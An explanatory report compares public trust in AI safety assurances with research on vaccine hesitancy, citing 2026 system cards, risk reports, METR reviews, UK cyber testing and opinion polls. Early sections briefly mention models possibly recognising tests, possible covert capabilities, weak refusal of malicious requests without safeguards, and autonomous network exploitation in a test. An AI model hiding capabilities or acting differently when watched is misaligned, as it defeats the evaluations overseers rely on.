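# What makes publics trust or reject assurances that an AI system is safe

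## What is an AI safety assurance, and why compare it with a vaccine recommendation?

An AI safety assurance is a statement to the public that the risks of an AI system are acceptably low. It may come with hundreds of pages of test results or no evidence at all. Companies issue assurances when they release a model, outside evaluators issue them after looking at a company's evidence, and governments issue them when they test a system or permit its use. Most people who hear an assurance will never read the evidence behind it, and could not judge it if they did. Vaccine programmes have dealt with people in the same position for much longer, and researchers have studied closely how those people make up their minds.

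### Who gives assurances, and in what form

Developers usually give the first assurance, and their standard document is the system card, a report published with a new model that describes the tests the company ran and the risks it found. A typical one is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) as "low rather than very low" because recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This is still an assurance, but it is weaker than before, and a reader who skims for the word "low" will miss the change.

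A card makes many claims, and some may be more reassuring than others, so it can't be reduced to a yes or no on whether the system is safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the "low" rating for catastrophic misalignment. It also reported that the model, when run as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model the company had evaluated. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, covers jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), replies to users under 18, health advice, false statements and deception of users.

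Risk reports are closer to an argument. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, check cases of this sort. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The terms of a review matter as much as its verdict. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"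 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, though they called their review relatively lightweight.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding standard in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for third-party work that verifies a developer's safety claims and evaluates its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They sort audits into four levels. The auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies at the lower levels, but can rule out material deception by the company at the highest. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at the first level and judged the top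 two not yet feasible.

Government institutes run their own tests, and the results can alarm people as easily as reassure them. On December 1 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI built a simulated company network without deliberately planting a way in, then tested whether OpenAI's models could find and exploit one unaided. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their defences. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result shows what the models can do without them but doesn't establish how the public versions behave.

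A regulator's permission has legal force, which the other documents lack. The driverless taxis that carried paying passengers in San Francisco in 2026 ran under permits from two California agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission. A permit works as an assurance even if it isn't worded as one, because passengers and pedestrians will take it to mean that somebody checked the taxis' safety.

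### Belief, trust, use and support

People who are asked whether they "trust AI" may answer any of four questions: whether they believe the claim about how low the risks are, whether they trust the claimant enough to depend on it in matters they cannot check, whether they use the system, and whether they support its release for others as well as for themselves.

Ruth, a hypothetical bookkeeper at a haulage firm, uses an AI assistant every day because her employer has built it into the accounting software and her job now requires it. She has heard that its maker says the risk of catastrophe is low, and she thinks that is probably right, since earlier versions caused no disaster that she knows of. But she does not trust the maker, which has twice rewritten its privacy terms. She would also rather the company held back the next version, because she worries about what it will do to junior jobs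 like her nephew's. Ruth would appear as an adopter in usage figures, a sceptic in a trust survey, and an opponent of the technology in a poll on regulation. If she changed employers, she might stop using the assistant without having changed her mind about anything.

Experts can also accept a safety claim while rejecting the developer's argument for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. The report relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence either way because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's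 evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because no public reports had appeared of the model automating a key field.

Vaccine researchers have also found that what people do can differ from what they think. The SAGE Vaccine Hesitancy Working Group's *What influences vaccine acceptance* (2013) noted that some hesitant people accept every vaccine but remain worried about them. A clinic's records would list these people as fully vaccinated, without showing that a negative news story might lead them to refuse the next dose.

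### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to depend on a person, organization or system that one cannot fully check. Trustworthiness is the other party's actual competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand, whether or not anyone trusts them. The public may distrust a careful laboratory or trust a careless one. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. By that standard, a publicity campaign that made people trust every AI developer a little more would help with the reliable developers but do harm with the rest.

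People could calibrate their trust more easily if they could inspect the evidence themselves. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publishing more of it would be enough, at least for the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and the rest take an expert to interpret. They add that the company has access to the details but also a conflict of interest, and that outsiders without that conflict may lack access.

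Even a specialist with time to study METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot retrace its reasoning from the published version. METR had unusually deep access and could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and did so, adding that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers are left to ask who METR is, who pays it, what it was free to publish and whether it has been right before.

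Judging the speaker is therefore reasonable, and most people do it all the time with doctors and mechanics. They rely on messenger credibility, which is how competent, honest and well-meaning they think the speaker is, and they can be wrong about it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, seemed to accept that the company's word isn't enough. In her foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), she wrote of its progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The proof she then offers is largely Anthropic's assessment of itself, so a reader who doesn't take the progress on faith still has to decide how far to rely on the company.

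### Vaccine hesitancy and its three factors

In 2012 the World Health Organization's vaccine advisers, the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE), set up a working group to find out why people turned down available vaccines. The SAGE Working Group on Vaccine Hesitancy (2014) defined hesitancy as "delay in acceptance or refusal of vaccines despite availability of vaccine services". Noni MacDonald, who led the drafting, presented the definition to a wider scientific audience in *Vaccine hesitancy* (2015).

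The last clause of the definition separates hesitancy from a lack of supply. A village can have low coverage because its clinic has run out of doses or because parents stay away from a well-stocked clinic, but only the second is hesitancy. The SAGE Working Group on Vaccine Hesitancy therefore warned against inferring hesitancy from coverage figures. It also found that hesitancy varies with the time, the place and the vaccine. Studies in Greece and the Netherlands linked higher education to more acceptance of vaccines, but studies in China and Israel linked it to less.

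The working group sorted the main influences under three headings.

**Confidence** is trust in the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, in the services that deliver it, and in the motives of the policy-makers who decide which vaccines people need. In 1999 American authorities decided to minimise the use of thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, in some vaccines, but explained their reasons badly. According to the working group, public confidence fell and refusals rose.

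**Complacency** means that people see little danger in the disease and so little need for the vaccine. Successful vaccination can cause complacency by making a disease such as measles so rare that parents compare a small risk from the injection with an illness they have never seen.

**Convenience** covers how easy the vaccine is to reach, afford and understand, and how much the service appeals to people. For example, Htike, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy in College Students Post COVID-19 Pandemic*, reviewed 67 studies of students and found that cost was one reason for hesitancy where the vaccine was not free. Only four studies reported cost as a factor, but on average it concerned about 58% of students in them, the highest figure for any factor. Fear of side effects was reported in 34 studies.

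During the 2009 influenza pandemic, many pregnant women in the Americas hesitated to get the vaccine, even though their own doctors advised it and there was strong evidence that the disease was dangerous to them. The SAGE Working Group on Vaccine Hesitancy noted that improving access did not reliably reduce their hesitancy.

Some critics object that the word "convenience" puts the burden on the individual when the fault may lie with the health system. Betsch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) shared this objection in *Beyond confidence*. They preferred "constraints" and added two factors to make a five-factor questionnaire. The three-factor version has lasted because it is easy to grasp, and it separates problems that need different remedies, since a reassuring leaflet does not help a parent who cannot afford the bus fare.

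### What vaccines offer as a comparison

Experts vouch for both vaccines and AI systems, and the public cannot test the safety of either for itself. A parent cannot run a clinical trial, and someone who uses a chatbot can check whether it plans a decent holiday but not whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. The clearest difference is that a vaccine protects against an outside danger, while an AI system may itself be the danger.

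Vaccination is also a useful comparison because records show what people did, such as whether a child has had the measles vaccine. *Parental childhood vaccine hesitancy and predicting uptake of vaccinations* (Obohwemu, Christie-de Jong and Ling, 2022) reviewed 34 studies of parents, of which 30 examined what parents had done and four examined what they intended to do. Researchers have also spent decades running field trials of reminders, home visits and other ways to raise uptake. The literature is incomplete, though, and in 2014 the SAGE Working Group on Vaccine Hesitancy called the evidence on what works against hesitancy "thin".

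Most of the studies that Obohwemu and colleagues reviewed were cross-sectional surveys, in which people answer questions once and researchers look for correlations among the answers. Such a survey might find that people who trust a regulator also use AI more. It cannot show whether trust led to use, use led to trust, or something else, such as age or income, produced both. The reviewers concluded that the studies could not establish how much influence each factor had. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each participant sees.

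In a randomised survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to groups and shows one group a message, such as "a government institute tested this model", and another a different message or none. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce is caused by the message. But this is an effect on what people say, usually minutes after reading a few lines on a screen. It doesn't show whether the effect would last a week or survive a competing headline.

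A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Respondents choose between two imaginary AI systems that differ at random in features such as price, accuracy, country of origin and who audited them. Suppose that people pick systems with an outside audit 58% of the time and systems without one 42% of the time. Because the other features vary independently of the audit, their effects cancel out on average, and the audit's effect is 16 percentage points. The researcher can compare that with the effect of a lower price. The figure depends on how much the other features vary, since an audit may matter less when the systems differ widely in accuracy. Respondents also give up nothing by choosing, and the experiment points out an audit that they might never notice in ordinary life.

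Field trials measure what people do when they face a real decision, so researchers don't need to ask them how they feel. A health service sends a reminder letter to a random half of the families on its list, and the researcher counts how many children from each half turn up. But a trial costs more, tests only one or two messages and often leaves the reason for the effect unclear, because the letter may have raised parents' confidence or just reminded them of the date. In a trial of AI assurances, it would also be hard to decide what to count. Ruth's daily log-ins would look like success, even though she would log in whatever the letter said.

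## How much confidence do publics have in those who vouch for AI, and what does it explain?

Polls from 2026 find that most Americans have little trust in the people who run AI companies and doubt that their government can regulate AI effectively. This lack of confidence may only partly explain why people reject safety assurances, and raising confidence may not lead more people to accept them. Vaccine researchers, who have studied the link between confidence and acceptance for longer, have found that confidence is associated with vaccination but leaves much of it unexplained, and that changing what people believe may not change what they intend to do.

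### What confidence explains about vaccination

Betsch and colleagues wrote their five-factor questionnaire because the existing ones measured little except confidence. They added two factors: calculation, or how much people search for and weigh information before deciding, and collective responsibility, or their willingness to get vaccinated to protect others. People rate how far they agree with three statements for each factor. The confidence statements are about whether vaccines are safe, whether they work, and whether public authorities decide "in the best interest of the community". A person can therefore score low on confidence by doubting the vaccine or by doubting the officials.

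The researchers ran three surveys. In the first, 1,445 Germans rated 35 candidate statements, and the researchers kept those that people tended to answer alike. The complacency statements measured how people make decisions more than whether they felt threatened by disease, so the researchers wrote new ones. They also changed "confident" to "completely confident" in the statement on safety, because it had been too easy to agree with. The second survey covered 1,003 Germans who matched the population in age and gender, and the third covered 350 American parents.

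In the second survey, confidence was the best predictor of how many of 11 vaccines people said they had received. Its coefficient was 0.22, which means that among people alike on the other factors, those one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher in confidence had typically received about a fifth of a standard deviation more vaccines. Constraints (−0.14) and complacency (−0.11) were associated with fewer vaccines, while calculation and collective responsibility made no detectable difference. Confidence alone accounted for 8% of the variation in vaccine numbers, all five factors together for 11%, and the five factors plus age, gender and education for 15%.

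The questionnaire explained flu vaccination better when it asked about the flu vaccine specifically. Among 543 Germans over 60, answers about vaccines in general accounted for about 35% of the variation in who had been vaccinated against flu, while answers about the flu vaccine accounted for 58%. Each extra point of confidence in the flu vaccine, on a five-point scale, was associated with five times the odds of having had it. Asking specifically about the measles vaccine made no difference, but 93% of the 144 parents in that group had vaccinated their child, so there was little variation to explain.

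Confidence wasn't always the strongest predictor, either. Among the American parents, it was the only factor that clearly predicted whether they had had a flu vaccine themselves, but constraints and calculation were the ones that predicted whether their child had had the measles vaccine. Parents who weighed the decision more carefully were more likely to have vaccinated their child. Betsch and colleagues advised caution about these differences because they had run many tests and only some of the results remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

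All three surveys compared present attitudes with past vaccinations. A mother may be confident because her child had the measles vaccine without trouble, and her confidence would then not explain why she went to the clinic. Betsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the scores predict future vaccination.

### Correcting a false belief

If people turn down a vaccine only because they have the facts wrong, giving them the right facts should change their minds. *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 1,759 American parents in the summer of 2011, using the false belief that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism.

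The parents first answered questions about their attitudes to vaccines. About 12 days later, the researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. One group read a correction that gave the evidence against a link with autism. Another read about the symptoms and dangers of the three diseases, a third read a mother's account of her baby's time in hospital with measles, and a fourth saw pictures of children with the diseases. The control group read about feeding birds. The three health texts came almost word for word from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, so the trial tested the kind of message officials were using.

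The correction almost halved the odds of a parent agreeing more strongly that some vaccines cause autism in healthy children. But neither the correction nor any of the other messages made parents more willing to give the MMR vaccine to a future child. The correction made the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines less willing. In this group, an estimated 70% of parents in the control condition said they would be "very likely" to give the vaccine, compared with 45% of those who had read the correction.

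The alarming messages also had unwanted effects. The mother's story was about the disease, but in the same third of parents it raised the estimated share who thought serious side effects from the vaccine were very likely, from 7.7% to 13.8%. The pictures of sick children strengthened the belief that vaccines cause autism.

Nyhan and colleagues suggested that when reluctant parents lost one objection, they called others to mind. That would fit their finding that the correction did not significantly reduce worry about side effects. Parents may have accepted that the vaccine does not cause autism while still thinking it unsafe. If so, the trial is evidence against the idea that people only lack information, but it gives little evidence of what would have happened if the parents' confidence had risen.

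The fall from 70% to 45% is weaker evidence than the absence of any rise. It comes from one third of the sample, and the estimate of how differently the least and most favourable parents reacted is very imprecise, with plausible odds ratios from 1.2 to 57. Nearly all parents who already liked vaccines intended to use them, so no message could have raised their intentions much. The researchers measured only intentions and did not tell parents the information came from the CDC.

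Later experiments have had mixed results. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* followed up Nyhan's trial by testing an exercise that has made people more receptive to other health messages, but the exercise did not increase parents' intention to vaccinate. However, the review *Nudging toward vaccination* describes an American trial in which science-based messages influenced adults' intentions. One was a video of Anthony Fauci, then head of a national institute for infectious diseases, giving figures on how contagious measles is and how safe the vaccine is.

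An AI company could run into the same difficulty. If it disproved a rumour that its chatbot secretly records conversations near the phone, customers might believe the proof and still not want the company's next model, because the rumour was only one of their concerns.

### Confidence in AI's guarantors in 2026

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 3% of American adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have made the answers harsher. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, so temporary alarm is probably not the main reason for the low trust.

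Of the same people, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were against it. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both years.

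The overall figure held steady at 59%, but the parties diverged. In 2024 Republicans and Democrats doubted the companies about equally, but by 2026 Republicans had become less doubtful (53%) and Democrats more so (65%). Opinions of the government moved in the same directions and further, with doubt among Democrats rising from 54% to 74%. Between those years, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Pew's results therefore probably partly reflect people's opinion of whoever was in office, which an AI regulator could do little to change.

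A third pollster, Verasight, surveyed 1,690 American adults in June, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of one of the company's models. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reported that twice as many Americans trusted the government to judge a model's safety as trusted Anthropic (30% to 14%). However, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, according to a later summary of the same survey, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

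Verasight also asked about the motives behind regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of those surveyed, 43% thought the regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and a third were unsure. Doubt about the companies' motives concerns honesty more than competence, so someone who holds it could agree that a company's engineers are highly competent and still discount what the company publishes about safety.

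Americans can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still prefer its judgment on safety to a company's. In Pew's survey, two thirds doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. Yet in Verasight's survey, 80% wanted it to have the authority to block a risky system, and 49% thought it should generally have the final say when it disagreed with a company about safety, while 16% would leave the decision to the company. These answers are compatible because Pew asked whether the government was good enough, while Verasight asked whether it was better than the alternative.

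The largest source outside the United States is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. KPMG helped pay for the study, and the university team ran it independently. Just over 48,000 people in 47 countries answered online between November 2024 and January 2025, so the figures are older than the American polls. People had most confidence in universities and healthcare organisations to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. They had less confidence in governments, with 40% reporting low confidence. Confidence in big technology companies varied widely between richer and poorer countries.

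A headline figure can also depend heavily on how answers are grouped. In advanced economies, Gillespie and colleagues counted 64% of people as having "moderate to high" confidence in big technology companies, combining the 30% who had high confidence with the 34% who chose "moderate". If they had instead grouped the moderates with the 36% who had low confidence, they could have reported that 70% lacked high confidence, which would have looked much more like Quinnipiac's result.

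The level of confidence measured in a poll depends partly on the questions. When Betsch and colleagues gave seven questionnaires to the same 350 parents, the parents appeared highly confident in vaccines on two of them and much less confident on another. Comparisons over time with the same wording, such as Pew's, are therefore safer than comparisons between pollsters.

### What the polls do not ask

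These questions ask about leaders, companies and governments as a whole. None of them describes a safety assurance and asks people whether they believe it. In November, for example, YouGov asked Americans *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026). Respondents have to average over several companies and everything their leaders have said, on safety or anything else. A pollster could easily tell people that a company has tested its new model, rates the risk of catastrophe as low and has published its reasons, and then ask whether they think the risk is in fact low.

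Ruth, the bookkeeper, would probably tell a Quinnipiac pollster that she had "not so much" trust in AI company leaders, yet she believes what the maker of her software says about the risk of catastrophe. Her neighbour might like that company's chief executive but never have heard that it publishes safety reports. The poll would count Ruth as distrustful and her neighbour as trusting, although only Ruth has accepted an assurance.

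Verasight's question about Anthropic comes closest, since it concerned a particular model and a particular disagreement about its safety. But most people declined to answer it, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on AI company leaders. Part of the difference is that Verasight let people say they did not know enough, but it's also likely that many Americans have a firm view of the industry and no view about the safety of any given model. The evidence on older Germans and the flu vaccine suggests that general attitudes can predict a specific choice much less well than attitudes about that choice.

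People may also worry about dangers that an assurance doesn't cover. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents doing harm on their own. In Pew's survey, 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Even if a company persuaded everybody that its model would not turn against its makers, most of these worries could remain.

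Support for independent standards is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In Verasight's survey, 89% of people wanted outside reviews of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to disclose their safety test results. These people want somebody to check, but they might not believe the reviewer or notice the review. Gillespie and colleagues came closer to measuring this by asking people whether various safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. On average 83% agreed, and the lowest figure, 74%, was for assurance by an independent third party. But almost any sensible precaution will sound good in a list, and people were predicting their reactions to safeguards they had not seen.

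### What goes with trust in AI

Gillespie and colleagues also tried to explain why some people trust and accept AI more than others. They used structural equation modelling, in which researchers draw a diagram of what they think influences what, then estimate the strength of each influence from the survey answers. In their diagram, four groups of factors influence trust in AI systems, and trust influences acceptance, meaning how far people accept and approve of the use of AI.

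The institutional group combines the belief that current laws and safeguards make AI use safe with confidence in governments, companies, universities and health organisations to use AI in the public interest. The other three groups are the benefits people expect from AI, their knowledge of it, and their concern about its risks. Each group can affect acceptance directly or through trust. The effect of trust on acceptance has a strength of 0.43, so the last column below multiplies each group's effect on trust by 0.43 and adds its direct effect on acceptance.

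| Influence | Effect on trust | Direct effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

In this model, institutions matter most for both trust and acceptance. They matter much more than expected benefits for trust, but only modestly more for acceptance, so among people who trust AI equally, those who expect more benefit from it are more inclined to accept it. Concern about risks hardly matters. Gillespie and colleagues think this helps explain why people use AI despite their worries.

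Gillespie and colleagues' model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust and 72% of the variation in acceptance, whereas Betsch and colleagues could explain only 11% of the variation in people's vaccinations. Much of the gap is probably because Betsch and colleagues used attitudes to predict something people had done, while Gillespie and colleagues used attitudes to predict other attitudes from the same questionnaire. Some of these attitudes are nearly the same. For example, saying that the law makes AI safe and that those who run it have the public's interests at heart is close to saying that AI is trustworthy.

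The study's simple correlations show the same pattern. Confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI correlates at 0.54 with trust in AI systems and 0.52 with acceptance, but only 0.40 with use. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, so confidence shares about 29% of its variation with trust and 16% with use.

Combining all the institutions in one group can also hide differences in their effects. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analyzed them separately, using a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They examined who supported slowing down AI development and who supported banning some advanced kinds, such as AI smarter than humans. The figures are again in standard deviations.

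Trust in government was associated with more support for an AI slowdown (0.23), and trust in AI companies with less (−0.27). For bans, the association was similar for trust in government (0.20) but weaker for trust in companies (−0.11). Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who trust the government expect its intervention to work, while people who trust the companies see less need for it. If they are right, greater trust in government might make people more willing to demand restrictions on AI rather than more relaxed about it.

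Each of these figures, however, compares people with the same level of trust in the other parties, and the different kinds of trust tend to go together. Americans who said they trusted governments on AI usually trusted AI companies too (a correlation of 0.68), as well as AI technologies (0.62). Without adjustment, people who trusted governments more were less likely to support a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28). The relationship became positive, at 0.09 for that single question, only after Bullock and colleagues held the other kinds of trust constant.

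The larger figure of 0.23 comes from an index that adds two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Those questions measure belief in the government's ability more than trust in its intentions. Belief in its ability may matter more here, since people have little reason to support a rule they think nobody can enforce.

Perceived risk predicted support for limits on AI more strongly than any kind of trust did. People who saw AI as more dangerous were much more likely to support a slowdown (0.49) or bans (0.59). Once Bullock and colleagues accounted for perceived risk, trust in companies was no longer clearly related to support for bans. In Gillespie and colleagues' model, however, concern about risks made almost no difference to whether people accepted AI. The surveys differ in year, country and questions, but a rough comparison suggests that fear may do little to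 stop people from accepting AI in general while still making them much more likely to want limits on its development. Complacency would then make a slowdown seem unnecessary, rather than keep people away from the product as it does with vaccines.

### Why more confidence might not bring more acceptance

A company or government cannot conclude from the KPMG and Melbourne model that raising confidence in institutions would increase trust and acceptance. The data come from a cross-sectional survey, and the researchers assumed the direction of the arrows in the diagram. Bullock and colleagues said that they could not test causes with their data and that doing so would require experiments. The influence could run the other way. For instance, someone who has used a chatbot for a year without coming to harm might conclude that the rules must be adequate.

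A third factor, such as optimism about technology, could also produce both confidence in institutions and acceptance of AI. If optimism correlated at 0.72 with each of them, confidence and acceptance would correlate at 0.52 (0.72 × 0.72) even if neither affected the other. Gillespie and colleagues found that same correlation of 0.52. In this hypothetical case, a campaign that raised confidence without making people more optimistic would not increase acceptance.

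Some of the survey's results hint that a general outlook of this kind influences people's answers. 83% of people were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, but they still answered the question about whether the laws were good enough, so many of them can't have been judging actual safeguards. Income may also matter. High earners were about twice as likely as low earners to trust AI, and 69% of high earners thought existing regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners. High earners may have more reason to expect that they will benefit from the technology and that the authorities will treat them well.

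The model also pools answers from all 47 countries, which makes its results harder to interpret. In India and China, for instance, people tend to have high confidence in institutions and to use AI a great deal, for reasons that may include fast economic growth and what people feel free to tell a pollster. Such differences between countries strengthen the overall correlation, but they don't show what would happen if Canadians became more confident in their government.

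Even if confidence does cause acceptance, the size of the effect would depend on how that confidence was raised. A government might raise confidence in its oversight of AI by hiring inspectors and publishing their findings, or by buying advertisements. The survey question would record either as an increase in confidence, but the public might well respond differently, particularly after the first serious accident. Nyhan's trial is also a reason for caution, since a correction changed the belief it targeted without making parents more willing to vaccinate.

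Changes over time are a slightly better test than a single survey of whether confidence in regulation explains trust in AI. Gillespie and colleagues had asked many of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022. By the end of 2024, people's willingness to rely on AI systems had fallen in most of those countries, while their average rating of the adequacy of laws and regulation had not changed. A loss of faith in regulation therefore probably did not cause the fall in trust. Gillespie and colleagues think trust fell because people had learned more about what the tools get wrong, as far more of them were now using AI at work.

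## Does it matter who gives the assurance?

Vaccine researchers have found that the messenger can matter, though often by only a few percentage points, and that the wrong messenger can put people off. Most of their experiments measured what people said they would do, and only a few counted vaccinations. There is less evidence about AI. In one experiment on AI's environmental effects, it made almost no difference whether people read about a scientist's findings or a news article.

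### What makes a messenger credible

People may consider a messenger competent but doubt its honesty or goodwill. Ruth, the bookkeeper, distrusts the company behind her AI assistant but doesn't doubt the skill of its engineers, so publishing their qualifications would do little to gain her trust.

Most people can't check whether a company is competent or honest, so they also look for signs that it shares their values. In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) found that people trusted those responsible for a technology, such as nuclear power, more if they thought those people shared their values. People with more trust also saw lower risks and greater benefits. But the data came from questionnaires, and people who already like nuclear power may conclude for that reason that those who run it share their values.

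Trust in whoever gives the assurance probably matters most when people know little about the hazard. In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked people about 25 hazards. People who trusted the authorities tended to see less risk and more benefit in hazards they knew little about, but for familiar hazards there was no clear connection. AI poses both familiar and unfamiliar hazards. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant can judge for themselves whether it makes things up, but few people have any experience that would help them judge a claim that it would not help a terrorist.

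### Speaking against one's own interest

A statement is better evidence when the speaker would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is safe. She expects its maker to call it safe 95% of the time if it is, and 70% of the time if it isn't, because the company wants to sell it. The company's assurance is only 1.36 times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't (95 ÷ 70), so it should raise her estimate from 50% to about 58%.

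Now suppose that a campaigner who has opposed the company for years says the model is safe. Ruth thinks the campaigner would say this 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The statement is six times as likely if the model is safe, so it should raise her estimate to about 86%. The campaigner doesn't need to know more about the model than the company does, as long as Ruth believes the campaigner would rather have said the opposite.

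The same reasoning applies to groups. When a politician praises something that their own supporters distrust, those supporters can't dismiss the praise as propaganda from the other side. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls such a speaker a "counter-stereotypical messenger". The politician also shares the supporters' values, or seems to, so an experiment may show that the message worked but not whether it worked because the praise was surprising or because of the shared identity.

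The audience must also know the speaker's interests. Ruth might give too much weight to a campaigner who, unknown to her, had just taken a job with the company.

### Doctors as messengers

*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* provides some of the strongest evidence that information about a trusted group's views can change behaviour. In February 2021, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 89% trusted the approved vaccines. The public underestimated this share. In a sample of 2,101 adults, the average guess was 61% and the most common was 50%.

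The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers, and showed the other half nothing about the survey. Two weeks later, those who had seen the charts estimated doctors' trust to be about 5 percentage points higher than the others did, which closed only a small part of the gap between their guesses and the truth. They were also about 3 percentage points more likely to say they intended to get vaccinated.

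Most of these people could not get a vaccine until weeks or months later, so Bartoš and colleagues kept surveying them until the end of November. From July, when every adult could get a vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about 4 percentage points more likely to have had at least one dose, and the gap persisted. Between 70% and 75% of the control group had been vaccinated by then, so the charts had persuaded roughly one in seven of those who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated. People reported their own vaccinations, but the researchers checked the answers against another agency's survey and official certificates, and found no sign that the charts had led people to lie.

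Nyhan and colleagues corrected a false belief about a vaccine without making parents more willing to use it. Vaccinations did rise when Bartoš and colleagues corrected a false belief about doctors' opinions. This may be because a fact about autism addresses only one worry, while a doctor's overall opinion reflects side effects, effectiveness and anything else a patient might raise. But the two experiments differed in country, vaccine and year, so this is only a guess.

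The Czech result may not hold everywhere, either. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* describes studies from December 2021 in which people who saw more agreement among scientists supported vaccination more, but the researchers found no evidence that the perception caused the support. By then most people in rich countries had been vaccinated, and the rest may have been harder to persuade. Bartoš and colleagues also didn't compare doctors with any other messenger, so their experiment shows that news of doctors' agreement can work, but news of pharmacists' agreement might have worked as well.

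Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, compared messengers face to face. They recruited more than 1,300 Black men at barbershops and flea markets in and around Oakland, California, and invited them to a free clinic. About half came. The researchers randomly assigned each of these men to one of 14 male doctors, six of them Black, and showed him the doctor's photo on a tablet. He then chose from four health tests and a flu vaccine, and could change his choices after meeting the doctor.

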